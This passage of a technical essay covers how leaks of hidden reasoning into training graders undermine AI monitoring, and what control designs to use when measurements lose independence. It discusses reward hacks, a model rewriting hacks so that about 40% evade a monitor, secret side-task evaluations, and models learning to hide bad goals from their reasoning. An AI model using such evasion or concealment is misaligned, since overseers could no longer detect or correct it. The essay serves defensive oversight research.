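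A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that training on the proxy can still be the better choice if it improves the models enough. It also questions the assumption that each new attempt is independent. If the same people produce every model by similar methods, each failure is evidence that the methods are poor.

Suppose the recipe is equally likely to be one that makes 10% bad models or one that makes 50%, for an average of 30%. A model that passes at the first attempt is bad with probability 4.5%, as before. If three models fail and the fourth passes, the recipe is probably the one that makes 50% bad models. The fourth model is then bad with probability 9.4%, even if the three failed models are discarded.

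A company can soundly reject models until one passes if it trains a new model each time with the same recipe, lets no result influence the next model, and counts the failures when it estimates the risk. Retesting the same model breaks the first condition. If the detector's errors are random each time, a bad model has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five tries, and about 15% of the models accepted this way are bad.

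Changing the recipe after each failure breaks the second condition. In the original example, 30 of every 100 models are bad, and the detector catches 27 of them. Suppose the team keeps adjusting the recipe until these 27 pass, but only half have become good and the rest are now bad in a way that the detector misses. The share of bad models has fallen from 30% to 16.5%, but all the bad ones now pass, so 18% of the models that pass are bad. The team has trained against the detector by hand. It does better than plain rejection only if fewer than about 4% of its repairs hide the fault instead of fixing it.

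A team still has to learn from failures, and it can do so more safely by diagnosing them with one detector and deciding what to ship with another that uses different evidence. It can also write a short list of recipes before testing and discard those that fail often, which leaks much less information from the test than designing each new recipe around the last failure. The counting argument behind the Ladder provides little assurance here because it relies on averages over many cases. A large error in such an average is very unlikely, but a miss by a single detector with a 10% miss rate is not.

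### A budget of looks

The company should first decide what counts as a look at a held-out result. A sensible definition is any time the result reaches a person or program that can change the agent, its instructions, its data or the decision to release it. Opening a chart of the results counts, even if nobody changes anything that day.

It can then base the budget on the error it can tolerate. The table shows the error bound for the last model accepted, calculated using the one-bit formula with 95% confidence.

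| Looks allowed | Improvements allowed | Error with 1,000 cases | Error with 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.3 points | 1.9 points |
| 20 | 3 | 7.0 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 7 | 10.5 points | 4.7 points |

These are upper bounds, and actual errors will usually be smaller. But a company with 1,000 test faults cannot rely on these bounds to detect a three-point improvement, even if it checks the results only once. It needs more test faults or a larger improvement.

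The next decision is who may see which result. *MAGNET* (2026), an automated research system, uses one evaluation set to find errors, choose models and decide when to stop, and its description acknowledges the risk of overfitting. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) instead defines two evaluators, one that the research agent may consult freely and one that tests whether the gains carry over. The support desk could use three sets:

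| Set | Who sees the results | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Practice faults | All developers and their coding agents, in full | None |
| Gate faults | An evaluator outside the team, who tells developers only "better" or "not better" | 20 looks or 3 improvements |
| Final faults, with telephone calls to customers | The evaluator, then the manager who decides on release | One look at one frozen version |

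Before the final look at the held-out measurements, the team should record the exact version, the scoring rule, the exclusions and the result that would block release. The evaluator should log every look, including those that led to no change. If the version fails and the team uses the result to repair it, the next version needs a new final held-out set.

Fresh cases can come from the 1,000 tickets the desk closes each fortnight. The evaluator can set aside a random share of them before any developer reads them, grouped by customer as before. In *The Everlasting Database*, Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues propose charging for each question and using the money to collect new data. A company could do the same internally by making each team pay for replacement cases when it requests a held-out measurement, which would also discourage unnecessary requests.

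The company should retire a test set when its budget runs out, when a developer or a coding agent has seen its individual cases, or when its error bound is larger than the improvements that still matter. Retired cases can go into the practice set. Meiklejohn adds that an opened set loses its independence only for the claims and versions it influenced, so it may still be useful for testing something unrelated.

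Replacing the cases is not enough if the team has adapted to a flaw in the measurement or if spillover has made the measurement less accurate. The company then has to stop using the recurrence search as its main check and measure the outcome another way, for example by reading the router's connection log.

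## Finding a leak and deciding what the evidence is still worth

A company must discover a leak before it can replace the compromised measurement, and leaks are easy to miss because training carries on as usual and the readings often look better than before. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen reasoning text that both companies had meant to keep out of training. Monitors read this text for signs of misconduct, and training on it can make it less informative.

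### The 2026 disclosures

In a December 2025 addition to the published description of its model Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) said that it still did not train on the chain of thought. However, graders had seen the reasoning of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, apparently because the company had not clearly decided whether to prevent this. During the training of Claude Opus 4.6, a technical error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of episodes (single attempts at a training task), mostly near the end.

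Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, stated that the company did not directly reward any particular way of reasoning. The report named one indirect influence, which was that Opus 4.6 had learned early on from transcripts of older models. Those models had learned from still older ones, some of which had been under pressure to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

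Anthropic disclosed a much larger error on 7 April 2026. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that reward code had access to the reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The affected tasks were operating software through its screens, office work, and a small set of problems in science, engineering and mathematics. In some cases the reward code included preference models, learned scorers that could have reacted to the content of the reasoning. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the earlier assurance about Opus 4.6 no longer held. Anthropic did not report what share of episodes was affected for these two models.

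The error therefore lasted through the training of at least three models. Anthropic redacted part of this passage in the public version, and the remaining text doesn't explain when the error began or how staff found it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that employees had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the disclosure.

OpenAI found its own errors by building a system that detects training on reasoning text and running it over past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which assesses OpenAI's account, reports that language-model graders had read the reasoning during part of the training of several released models. For one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. The review does not identify the affected tasks or how long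 the error lasted.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic published another risk report on 14 August, covering events up to 15 July. According to a summary on the trading platform Webull, reasoning leaked in 2.7% of episodes for two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic called this a lower bound and said that new controls should bring the share below 0.1%. The drop from 8% is encouraging, but its true size is unknown because 2.7% is a lower bound.

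Other faults were found only when someone went back through old records. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) points out that Anthropic's agents had unintended internet access 141,006 times in an evaluation. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review.

### Reading what the grader reads

The simplest test is to take a random sample of the exact inputs that the reward function received and look for anything that should not be there. If a share f of episodes contains hidden text, the chance that a sample of n inputs includes at least one of them is

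1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The table applies this formula to the published shares.

| Leak | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 inputs include one | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% | 110 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Upper limit of Anthropic's target | 0.1% | 10% | about 3,000 |
| Earlier error in Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

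At two minutes each, 100 inputs take a little over three hours to read. If the larger error affected around 8% of episodes for Opus 4.6, reading that many would almost certainly have found it before Anthropic trained Mythos Preview. Even if none of the 100 inputs shows a leak, one could still affect up to 3% of all inputs, twice the share at OpenAI.

The auditor has to sample the text that the grader actually received, after the software filled in every template. The auditor also needs to know which text was supposed to stay hidden, because reasoning in a grader's input looks normal to someone who thinks it belongs there. An auditor who overlooks half of the leaked inputs has to sample about twice as many inputs to have the same chance of finding the leak.

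A purely random sample is an inefficient way to find rare leaks. Reward code usually belongs to one set of tasks, so an error tends to affect every episode of some tasks and none of the others, as Anthropic's error stayed within three areas. Suppose training uses 500 sets of tasks, each with its own reward code, and one faulty set supplies 0.01% of the episodes. A random sample of 500 inputs has about a 5% chance of including a leaked one. A sample with one input from each set is certain to include one if the fault affects every episode in its set.

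The auditor can also divide the sample by time. If the same 0.01% all fell within the last 5% of training, the leak would affect 0.2% of the episodes in that period, and sampling about 1,500 inputs from the period would give a 95% chance of finding the leak. The end of training deserves this extra attention because little training follows that could undo the leak's effects.

A program can check every episode, because the company has both the reasoning and the grader's input. It could search the input for any run of twelve words from the reasoning. This would miss a summary of the reasoning or a number computed from it, and it would raise false alarms when the model repeated its reasoning in the answer. But it would find copied text even if it appeared in only one episode out of a million, which would be too expensive to do with human readers.

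The company should also measure how well its audit works. Anthropic checks its training tasks for faults before using them. It has found many this way, but it has not quantified the check's effectiveness and knows that some faulty tasks got through. One way to measure an audit's detection rate is to plant faults. If staff add 20 task sets that expose the reasoning and the audit finds 18, its detection rate is about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 99%. If an audit with a 90% detection rate found leaks in 2.7% of episodes, that would imply a true share of 3%.

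### Changing only the hidden part

Reading the inputs shows whether the reward function received hidden text, but not whether the text affected the reward. A program that checks the total in a spreadsheet may ignore the reasoning it receives, while a preference model may give a lower score because the model being trained wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat.

The direct test is to change the hidden part of a finished transcript, leave everything else alone, and compute the reward again. With c for the reasoning, o for the output and c′ for the altered reasoning, the quantity of interest is

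D = R(c′, o) − R(c, o)

If the reward code always gives the same score to the same input, a single transcript with a nonzero D proves that the hidden part affects the score.

At the support desk, the hidden part could be the customer's later tickets. Staff would take a closed conversation, add a second ticket about the same fault to the customer's history, and have the judge rescore the conversation. If the judge deducts 0.4 for returning problems, staff would see the drop within a few transcripts.

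Language-model judges often give slightly different scores to the same text, which makes small effects harder to detect. If repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.14, and staff would need nearly 400 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.02. They should also look at the absolute differences. If the hidden text raises half of the scores by 0.1 and lowers the other half by 0.1, the average effect is zero, but the reward still depends on the hidden text.

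Deleting the reasoning may lower every score equally, which would not affect training under GRPO, so a better test replaces it with the reasoning from another attempt at the same task. However, the borrowed reasoning may not match the answer, and if that mismatch changes the judge's score, the test will overstate the leak.

Random swaps will also miss a grader that reacts only to unusual content. Staff should write some replacements by hand, such as one where the agent admits that the router is probably still broken but says the customer will accept a restart. If the grader gives this version a lower score, training discourages the agent from admitting such things.

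The same test works on other parts of the process. According to Anthropic's update, a second exception to its rule was that some of the transcripts used for imitation had passed through filters with access to the reasoning. One can test such a filter by altering the reasoning in a transcript and checking whether the filter still keeps that transcript. Tests of the current filters and reward code would not reveal pressure on an older model whose transcripts the new model copied, so the company still needs its records of where the training data came from.

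This test also can't cover leaks that pass through people. Anthropic says that it doesn't train directly on its monitors but sometimes acts on what they find. To limit the influence, staff build a small fixed evaluation that reproduces the problem, tune their remedy against it, and take the training data for the remedy from a third source. Because they don't tune against the monitor, it can still show whether the remedy worked. How well this works depends on how often staff check the monitor again.

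### Signs in the readings

If a company can't access old grader inputs, or suspects a leak through a path it hasn't identified, it can look for signs in the readings, starting with the gap between reward and outcome. If the judge's scores rise while outcomes stay flat, the agent has probably learned to produce whatever the judge scores highly.

A leak of the outcome measurement can hide this sign, because the measured outcome then rises along with the reward, so the company also needs a measurement that did not leak. Suppose the support desk records these figures:

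| Reading | Before an update | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Average score from the judge | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Problems that don't return within 14 days | 90% | 96% |
| Customers who say by telephone that the router works | 80% | 80% |

The first two rows suggest that the update was a great success. The third suggests that something other than repairs is keeping customers from writing back, perhaps because the recurrence search has leaked into training. But with 1,000 tickets and 200 calls in each period, the six-point difference between the second and third rows is only 1.4 standard errors. With 800 calls, it would be 2.6 standard errors, which is enough to justify an investigation. The investigation would still have to rule out other explanations, such as a router fault that annoys customers but isn't bad enough to report.

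The corresponding check for a monitor is to measure its accuracy again on cases with known answers. Anthropic tested its training monitor this way, using realistic reward hacks and data that earlier research had shown to cause broader misbehaviour. The monitor caught all of the harmful data sets and flagged about 90% of the hacks often enough for staff to rate them as severe. Among the hacks it missed, some completed only the part of a task that the grader would check, and in one the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. In a later edition, Anthropic clarified that the test had covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

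Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite hacks that the monitor reliably caught, to make them harder to detect. With one attempt, the rewriting lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but every hack still counted as severe. With up to 50 attempts, and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold. Anthropic regards the second setting as unrealistically hard because it does not train against this monitor. That judgment is fair as long as the monitor's verdicts stay out of the reward. If they leaked into it, the model would get many attempts with feedback, and the second result would be more relevant.

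Tests on a fixed collection of old hacks may also miss new ways in which the trained model cheats, so the company needs fresh examples from the model itself, labeled using hidden tests or technicians' visits rather than the model's reasoning or the monitor. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a detection rate has fallen from 90% to 80%, a team needs about 200 hacks from before training and another 200 from after it. The team should also collect honest cases, because training against one monitor can make another raise more false alarms.

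### What OpenAI's evidence could detect

Once a company has found a leak, it has to estimate the damage. OpenAI concluded that its leak was unlikely to have made its models' reasoning much less useful to monitors, and Redwood Research mostly agreed. The evidence shows which kinds of damage such an investigation can detect.

OpenAI first compared the affected grader with one that was not given the reasoning. The two agreed about as often as two versions of the grader without the reasoning whose prompts differed slightly. So including the reasoning did not change the scores in any obvious way.

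The comparison can't detect a small effect, because a change of prompt also causes disagreement. The reviewer guesses that two such prompts might disagree on 3% of cases. If the reasoning raised this to 4%, OpenAI would need about 5,300 comparisons of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a rise to 3.1%, it would need about 460,000. Redwood suggests it would be more informative to divide the average difference between the rewards with and without the reasoning by the standard deviation of the reward during training. This would show how much of the model's training signal could have come from its reasoning.

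OpenAI's second piece of evidence was a monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can tell from the reasoning what a model is doing. The score is called g-mean², and it is the product of two rates:

g-mean² = (share of relevant cases that the monitor detects) × (share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone)

A monitor that gets both right 90% of the time scores 0.81, while one that flags everything scores zero. OpenAI has released the code for the score and some of the evaluations behind it, but not those that rely on private or restricted data, so outsiders can repeat only part of the measurement.

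The score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, presumably without the exposed reasoning, and the score came out about the same. It did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A rerun is the best of these tests because it compares the affected model with one trained without the exposure. But training runs can differ a lot by chance, as Zhou and Tao's did, so a single rerun leaves considerable uncertainty.

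A steady average can also hide a lost ability to detect rare cases. Suppose that the monitor detects 90% of relevant cases, and that one relevant case in a thousand is an admission of a dangerous goal. If the monitor used to catch all of these admissions and the model has stopped making them, the detection rate falls from 90% to 89.9% and the score from 0.810 to 0.809. Nobody would notice, although these may be the cases that matter most. If the evaluations contain no such cases, the loss won't change the score at all.

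### Redwood's doubts and guesses

Redwood's main objection is that OpenAI's two main tests could have missed a narrow change in the model's reasoning. For example, if GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marked it down only in those episodes, the model could have learned to stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. Both tests would probably still have come out as they did. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

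Whether so little pressure could have an effect depends on the amount of training. The review says this scenario accounts for 1.5 in 10,000 of all episodes, but 0.1% of 1.5% is 1.5 in 100,000, ten times less. The larger figure fits another case in the review, in which access to the reasoning changes the score in 1% of the affected episodes. The reviewer guesses that the whole training run might have involved ten trillion tokens, of which up to 1.5 billion would have come from such episodes. OpenAI treats the actual total as commercially sensitive, and this outsider's guess could be far off. If it is roughly right, even a tiny share of the run could amount to more training than most published experiments on the subject have used.

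The reviewer also has to assume something about how weak pressure adds up. Write the reward as

R = R_o + ε R_c

where R_o depends on the output, R_c depends on the reasoning and varies about as much, and ε is small. The second term's contribution to the average update is proportional to ε. N episodes should therefore change the reasoning about as much as εN episodes in which the reward depended on nothing else. With an ε of 0.0001, a billion episodes would count as 100,000. The reviewer calls this an estimate, knows of no strong evidence against it, and expects that the leading companies know much more about it.

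OpenAI addressed the question of scale by deliberately rewarding certain properties of the reasoning, such as sounding more confident, and found that various amounts of training were not enough to change them. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models. Redwood finds this compelling for the properties tested. But training might remove a rare habit, such as admitting to a bad goal, sooner than it produces a confident tone, and Redwood would like OpenAI to test properties closer to those that cause concern.

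The reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry the leak had caused. He tentatively put the chance that the models had learned to suppress signs of bad goals or similar things at perhaps 3%. Both figures are personal judgements, and they depend on trusting OpenAI, which answered his most important questions by adding to its account but supported some claims with evidence it did not share. He wrote that a reader who suspected the company of reporting selectively should not find the account convincing.

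Redwood adds that this leak may not be the main reason to doubt the reasoning. Imitating older models and training on outputs can both change how a model reasons, and either could have had a larger effect than accidentally grading 1.5% of episodes. A company would therefore be wrong to go back to trusting the reasoning completely just because it had fixed the leak.

The support desk can reason about a clean test in the same way. Suppose it discovers that the judge could read later tickets during part of the training. Before any further test, it thinks there is a 60% chance that this did no harm, a 25% chance that it made the agent discourage many customers from writing back, and a 15% chance that it did so only for some rare kind of customer. Technicians then visit a sample of homes and find nothing unusual. The chance of this result might be 95% with no harm, 10% with widespread harm and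 90% with rare harm. The updated probabilities are

| Possibility | Before the visits | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | 60% | 78% |
| Widespread harm | 25% | 3% |
| Rare harm | 15% | 18% |

The test nearly rules out widespread harm, and the chance of any harm falls from 40% to about 22%. But the chance of rare harm goes up slightly, because the visits were unlikely to detect it. To learn more, the company would have to visit the kind of customers it is worried about instead of a larger random sample.

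### Which conclusions survive

A leak seldom makes a measurement worthless for every purpose, so it makes sense to review each conclusion that relied on the measurement separately.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had replaced the reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase and found that the model did just as well. This is evidence that, at least in mathematics, the model doesn't hide information in the exact wording of its reasoning. The leak hardly affects this conclusion, since the test concerns how the model uses its reasoning, not what it includes there.

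Conclusions about what the model would mention are more vulnerable. The SHADE-Arena evaluation tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In transcripts with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The leak could have contributed by teaching the model to keep things out of its reasoning. But Mythos Preview is also much more capable than its predecessors, and a second test of secret side tasks showed no clear change. The same error had also affected its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.6, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Anthropic says it does not know how much the leak changed the model's reasoning.

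Redwood makes a similar distinction. If a model has learned not to mention a bad goal, people lose a chance to discover it. But to carry out a complicated harmful plan, the model will probably still have to work through the steps in its reasoning, where a monitor can read them. After a leak, the absence of alarming statements is therefore weaker evidence about the model's goals, but monitoring for harmful actions may work nearly as well as before.

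After a leak, readings that indicate a problem often keep more of their value as evidence than readings that indicate none. Suppose a tenth of the support agent's ticket merges are attempts to hide a returning problem, and a monitor flags 90% of these and 5% of the honest merges. After a leak, the company fears the detection rate may have fallen as low as 40%, while the false alarm rate has stayed the same.

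| Monitor's verdict | Chance that the merge hides a problem, before the leak | The same chance if the detection rate has fallen to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 67% | 47% |
| Not flagged | 1.2% | 6.6% |

The company should still investigate flagged merges. But an unflagged merge is now more than five times as likely to contain a problem, so the company can no longer treat the lack of flags as reassuring. This calculation depends on the false alarm rate, which the company should also check.

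The date of the leak matters just as much. If the judge first received later tickets in June, recurrence figures for versions of the agent that finished training in May are still as reliable as before. The company could also compare those versions with later ones by running both on the same kinds of ticket, sending technicians to a random sample of the homes, and checking whether recurrence understates the remaining faults more for the later versions. This requires the old versions, the exact inputs to the judge, and a log of when each change went live. If the company kept none of these, it may have to treat every reading since the last clean audit as doubtful, and decide on that basis whether to stop training or go back to an earlier version.

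## Control designs for when independence is lost

A company that finds a leak still has customers to serve, so it must decide what the agent may do while nobody fully trusts the readings. Engineers at nuclear reactors and fuel depots have long faced a similar problem, because one faulty instrument can both cause a hazard and hide it. Regulators in those fields have written rules for such failures, and several comparable designs exist for learning systems.

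### Separating control from protection

A nuclear plant has a control system, which keeps the reactor at the power its operators want, and a protection system, which shuts the reactor down when a reading passes a limit. In the United States, General Design Criterion 24 requires the two to be separate enough that if one part of the control system fails, or if a shared part fails or is out of service, what remains still meets every reliability, redundancy and independence requirement for a protection system.

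The criterion allows the control and protection systems to share a sensor, but the plant has to compensate for the sharing. Suppose the control system uses one of the protection system's four pressure sensors, and that sensor reads too low. The control system may then raise the pressure while the protection system has only three working sensors, which must be enough even if one more fails. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) listed two accepted remedies in its 2007 review guidance. The plant can add sensors to the protection system, or the control system can compare several readings and use only a valid one.

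IEEE 603, an engineering standard that US nuclear regulations incorporate, has a rule for events that cause a hazard and also disable the protection against it. A correction sheet from IEEE (1995), the engineers' association that publishes the standard, contains a flow chart with three questions:

1. Does a credible event make a non-safety system act?
2. Does that action create a condition that calls for protection?
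3. Does the same event, or one of its consequences, also prevent the protection system from responding?

If all three answers are yes, the plant needs other equipment that the event cannot disable, such as channels that measure a different variable or measure the same variable with different instruments.

The three questions also apply to the support desk. Suppose a software fault hides customers' second messages, and the team trains the agent on recurrence. The fault makes hasty closures look successful, so training produces more of them. The fault also keeps the 14-day search from finding the problems that return. The answer to all three questions is yes, so the company needs a measurement that doesn't use those messages, such as the router's connection log.

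Two other parts of the NRC guidance apply to outcome measurements. A system that protects against a loss of coolant flow should normally measure the flow itself. If its designers use pump speed instead, they have to show that it represents the flow in every relevant event. And if tests cannot reveal a failure, reviewers must assume it has already happened when they check whether the system would survive another failure. The support desk could assume that its search already misses customers who have given up, and check whether its other measurements would be good enough without it.

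These rules may soon become more flexible. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a broad revision of reactor licensing. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, applicants could justify departures from the General Design Criteria within a licence application, without requesting a separate exemption. The agency hopes to have a final rule ready for its commissioners around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

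### A stuck gauge at Buncefield

Chemical plants and fuel depots follow IEC 61511, an international standard for automatic safety systems. It requires enough separation that a fault in the ordinary control system doesn't compromise the safety system. A device should not be part of a safety function that would be needed if the device failed, unless an analysis shows the risk is acceptable.

Engineers who apply the standard decide how much risk reduction a plant needs. They then divide it among independent layers of protection, as Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* explains. If operators miss an alarm one time in ten and an automatic shutdown fails one time in a hundred, both fail one time in a thousand, provided the failures are independent. If the alarm and the shutdown both rely on a gauge that sticks one time in a hundred, both fail at least one time in a hundred.

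Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, had two separate devices for monitoring its fuel. A gauge displayed the level and triggered three alarms. An independent switch, set above the alarm levels, was supposed to close the valves automatically. *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the accident, published by the COMAH Competent Authority, describes how both failed on 11 December 2005. At 3:05 in the morning the gauge stopped registering the rise in petrol, so none of its alarms could sound. The switch also failed, and by 5:37 petrol was spilling from the roof. The vapour exploded shortly after six. More than 40 people were injured, and the fire burned for five days.

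There were warnings before both failures. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, but staff had not recorded this in the defect log. They often cleared the fault by raising the gauge to the top and letting it settle again. Howard (2013), in *The Buncefield Incident*, adds that the gauge was working whenever the contractor's engineer left, so each visit seemed to have solved the problem.

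The switch had a lever for testing, and after each test a padlock had to hold the lever in its working position. The contractor that installed the switch apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and left it off. The periodic tests could therefore leave the switch disabled. A team can likewise leave its recurrence search in test mode if nobody checks that the search has gone back to reading real tickets.

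The two devices worked separately, but the same contractor had fitted the switch and maintained the gauge, and the same managers oversaw both without a reliable record of faults. The COMAH Competent Authority found that staff relied more on the switch because the gauge kept sticking, and more on the gauge because the switch was often inoperable.

A comparison with the incoming flow could have exposed the fault. The pipeline was delivering 550 cubic metres an hour, and at that rate a tank of 6,000 cubic metres gains about 1.5% of its capacity in ten minutes. A level reading that stayed flat for that long should have raised suspicion, unless fuel was also leaving the tank. Later versions of the gauge system could sound an alarm for such a mismatch, but the supervisors had no independent reading of the flow. Process Engineering's *Lessons from Buncefield* reports that the investigators recommended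 that depots prevent overfilling by independent, automatic means, because an operator may not respond to an alarm.

### Two votes out of three

Many safety systems have three channels and act when at least two of them call for a shutdown. One faulty channel then can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. If each channel fails to respond with probability p, independently of the others, the vote fails with probability

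3p² (1 − p) + p³

If p is 1%, the vote fails about 0.03% of the time. Now suppose a tenth of each channel's failures disable all three channels at once. These shared failures alone make the vote fail 0.1% of the time. The remaining 0.9% failure rate per channel adds 0.024% by the formula, so the total is about 0.12%, four times as high as with independent failures.

| Design | Chance that the vote fails |
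|---|---|
| Three channels, all failures independent | 0.030% |
| Three channels, a tenth of failures shared | 0.124% |
| The same, with separate failures halved | 0.106% |
| The same, with shared failures halved | 0.074% |
| Five channels needing three votes, same shared failures | 0.101% |

Adding or improving channels helps little once shared failures dominate. Engineers call these common-cause failures. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines them as simultaneous failures that a single event triggers through one fault or several related ones. Separately built judges that make the same errors are a similar case.

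How staff treat a channel they know is broken also matters. If they ignore it, both remaining channels must vote to shut down, and with independent failures the system fails 2% of the time. If they count it as a vote to shut down, either remaining channel is enough, and the system fails only 0.01% of the time, but there are more false alarms. Under the NRC guidance, computers automatically put a broken channel into a safe state, typically the one that counts as a vote to shut down, unless an operator has already bypassed the channel.

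The support desk might stop updating its agent if two of its three measurements (the recurrence search, the router logs and the telephone calls) get clearly worse. If the calls stop for a month, that measurement should count as worse. The company should also check where the three measurements get their list of customers. If they all use the ticket system's list and it omits the customers with the worst problems, all three will look good.

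### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, lets a plant or vehicle use a capable controller that nobody can fully verify. It adds a simpler, verified controller and a switch between the two. The switch has to act while the simple controller can still keep the system safe. Aviation engineers use the broader term "run-time assurance" for designs that monitor an unverified component and override it when necessary.

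A tank shows how to place the switching point. Imagine that a learned controller manages the filling of a 6,000-cubic-metre tank and that the simple controller does nothing but close the valves. Petrol arrives at up to 15 cubic metres a minute, the switch checks the level every minute, and the valves take five minutes to close. The switch should hand over as soon as

level + 15 × (1 + 5) ≥ 6,000

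that is, at 5,910 cubic metres. Whatever the learned controller does, the tank will not overflow if the level and these limits are correct.

If the gauge sticks at 4,000, the left side stays at 4,090 and the switch never acts. Verifying the simple controller doesn't help, since it never gets control. Giving it a task such as holding the level steady wouldn't help either, because it would read the same gauge. The mathematical guarantee covers errors in the learned controller, but only if the reading is accurate to within a known margin.

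One remedy is to give the switch its own sensor. Another is to have it assume the highest level the tank could have reached whenever no independent check has confirmed the reading. If somebody last confirmed a level of 4,000 cubic metres, the switch can add 15 cubic metres to that figure for every minute since then, and it will start to close the valves within 128 minutes. This limits the harm from a stuck gauge, but it interrupts filling if nobody confirms the level in time.

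At the support desk, the simple controller would be a fixed script or a member of staff. The switch can react to events that show up immediately, such as a large refund or a mention of a medical alarm, but the 14-day outcome comes too late, after the customer has received the reply. The fallback also needs enough capacity. The desk closes 500 tickets a week, so if its staff can handle only 200, handing them all the tickets would add 300 a week to the backlog.

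### Freezing the agent or going back

The simplest response to a leak is to stop all updates to the agent, which has to include changes to its written instructions and to any memory it keeps between tickets. The agent then learns nothing more from the bad signal, but it keeps what it has already learned, so an agent that has learned to discourage customers will go on doing so.

Freezing stops even a sound agent from improving. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, compared agents that stopped learning after a short initial phase with agents trained on the true reward. On three simulated robot tasks, the frozen agents performed much worse. They had barely started learning when they were frozen, so the loss for a mature support agent would probably be smaller, at least until new routers bring new faults.

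Returning to an earlier version also removes what the agent learned from the leak, if the company knows when the leak began. If it knows only that the leak began between May and July, it should return to a version from before May. It must also restore the earlier judge, because a judge retrained on returning tickets would reintroduce the leak. The earlier version must be free of the leak too. Anthropic's 2026 error affected at least three models, so returning from Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Opus 4.6 would not have avoided it.

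### Staying close to a trusted policy

A company that wants to keep training can limit how far the agent moves from a version it trusts. The usual limit is on the KL divergence, but it is weaker than it sounds. If a behaviour has probability q under the trusted policy and p under the new one, a KL limit of K guarantees only that

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ K

Suppose the trusted agent discourages a customer from writing back in 0.1% of conversations. A KL divergence limit of 1 allows the new agent to do this in up to 22% of them, and a limit of 0.1 allows up to 3.7%. The KL divergence averages over all behaviour, so the new agent can use the whole limit to make one rare behaviour more common if that increases its reward.

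Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits every behaviour separately. The system ranks the trusted policy's possible replies by estimated value, then picks at random from the top fraction q, weighted by how likely the trusted policy was to give each one. No reply can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. If q is one tenth, the discouraging conversations can rise from 0.1% to at most 1%, however wrong the estimates are. Choosing the best of ten samples has the same tenfold limit.

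The limit applies to whatever the system ranks. If it ranks whole conversations, the limit is a factor of ten. If it ranks each of five messages separately, the factors can multiply to 100,000, which offers no practical protection. Quantilisation also assumes that the trusted policy does serious harm so rarely that a tenfold increase would still be acceptable.

Any such limit can also block real improvements. Opryshko and colleagues tested this with the objective

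F = J − λD

where J is a policy's observed reward, D is its distance from a frozen safe policy and λ is the weight on the distance. A useful λ must rank a policy trained on the true reward above both the safe policy and a policy that hacks the reward. Suppose the safe policy earns 10, the good policy earns 20 at a distance of 2, and the hacking policy earns 50 at a distance of 4. The good policy beats the safe one only if λ is below 5, and it beats the hacking one only if λ is above 15. No value does both.

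This happened often in their four grid games. Each figure in the table is the share of ten training runs for which some useful λ existed, and each range covers two measures of distance.

| Game | Policies that choose randomly in proportion to estimated value | Policies that nearly always take the best-rated action |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0% | 40–60% |
| Absent Supervisor | 100% | 40–50% |
| Tomato Watering | 0% | 0–30% |
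| Rocks and Diamonds | 0% | 0% |

The test ranks three finished policies. It doesn't train an agent on the combined objective, and that training might have found a fourth policy. The researchers were also promoting an alternative. Still, the arithmetic applies whenever the hack yields far more reward than honest improvement and is no further from the trusted policy relative to the reward it yields.

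### Requiring agreement and removing permissions

A company can also act on the lowest of several estimates, accepting an update only if every measurement shows an improvement. If three measurements have equally large, normally distributed errors, an update with no effect appears to be an improvement on any one of them half the time. It passes all three 12.5% of the time if the errors are independent, 25% if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, and 50% if the errors are identical.

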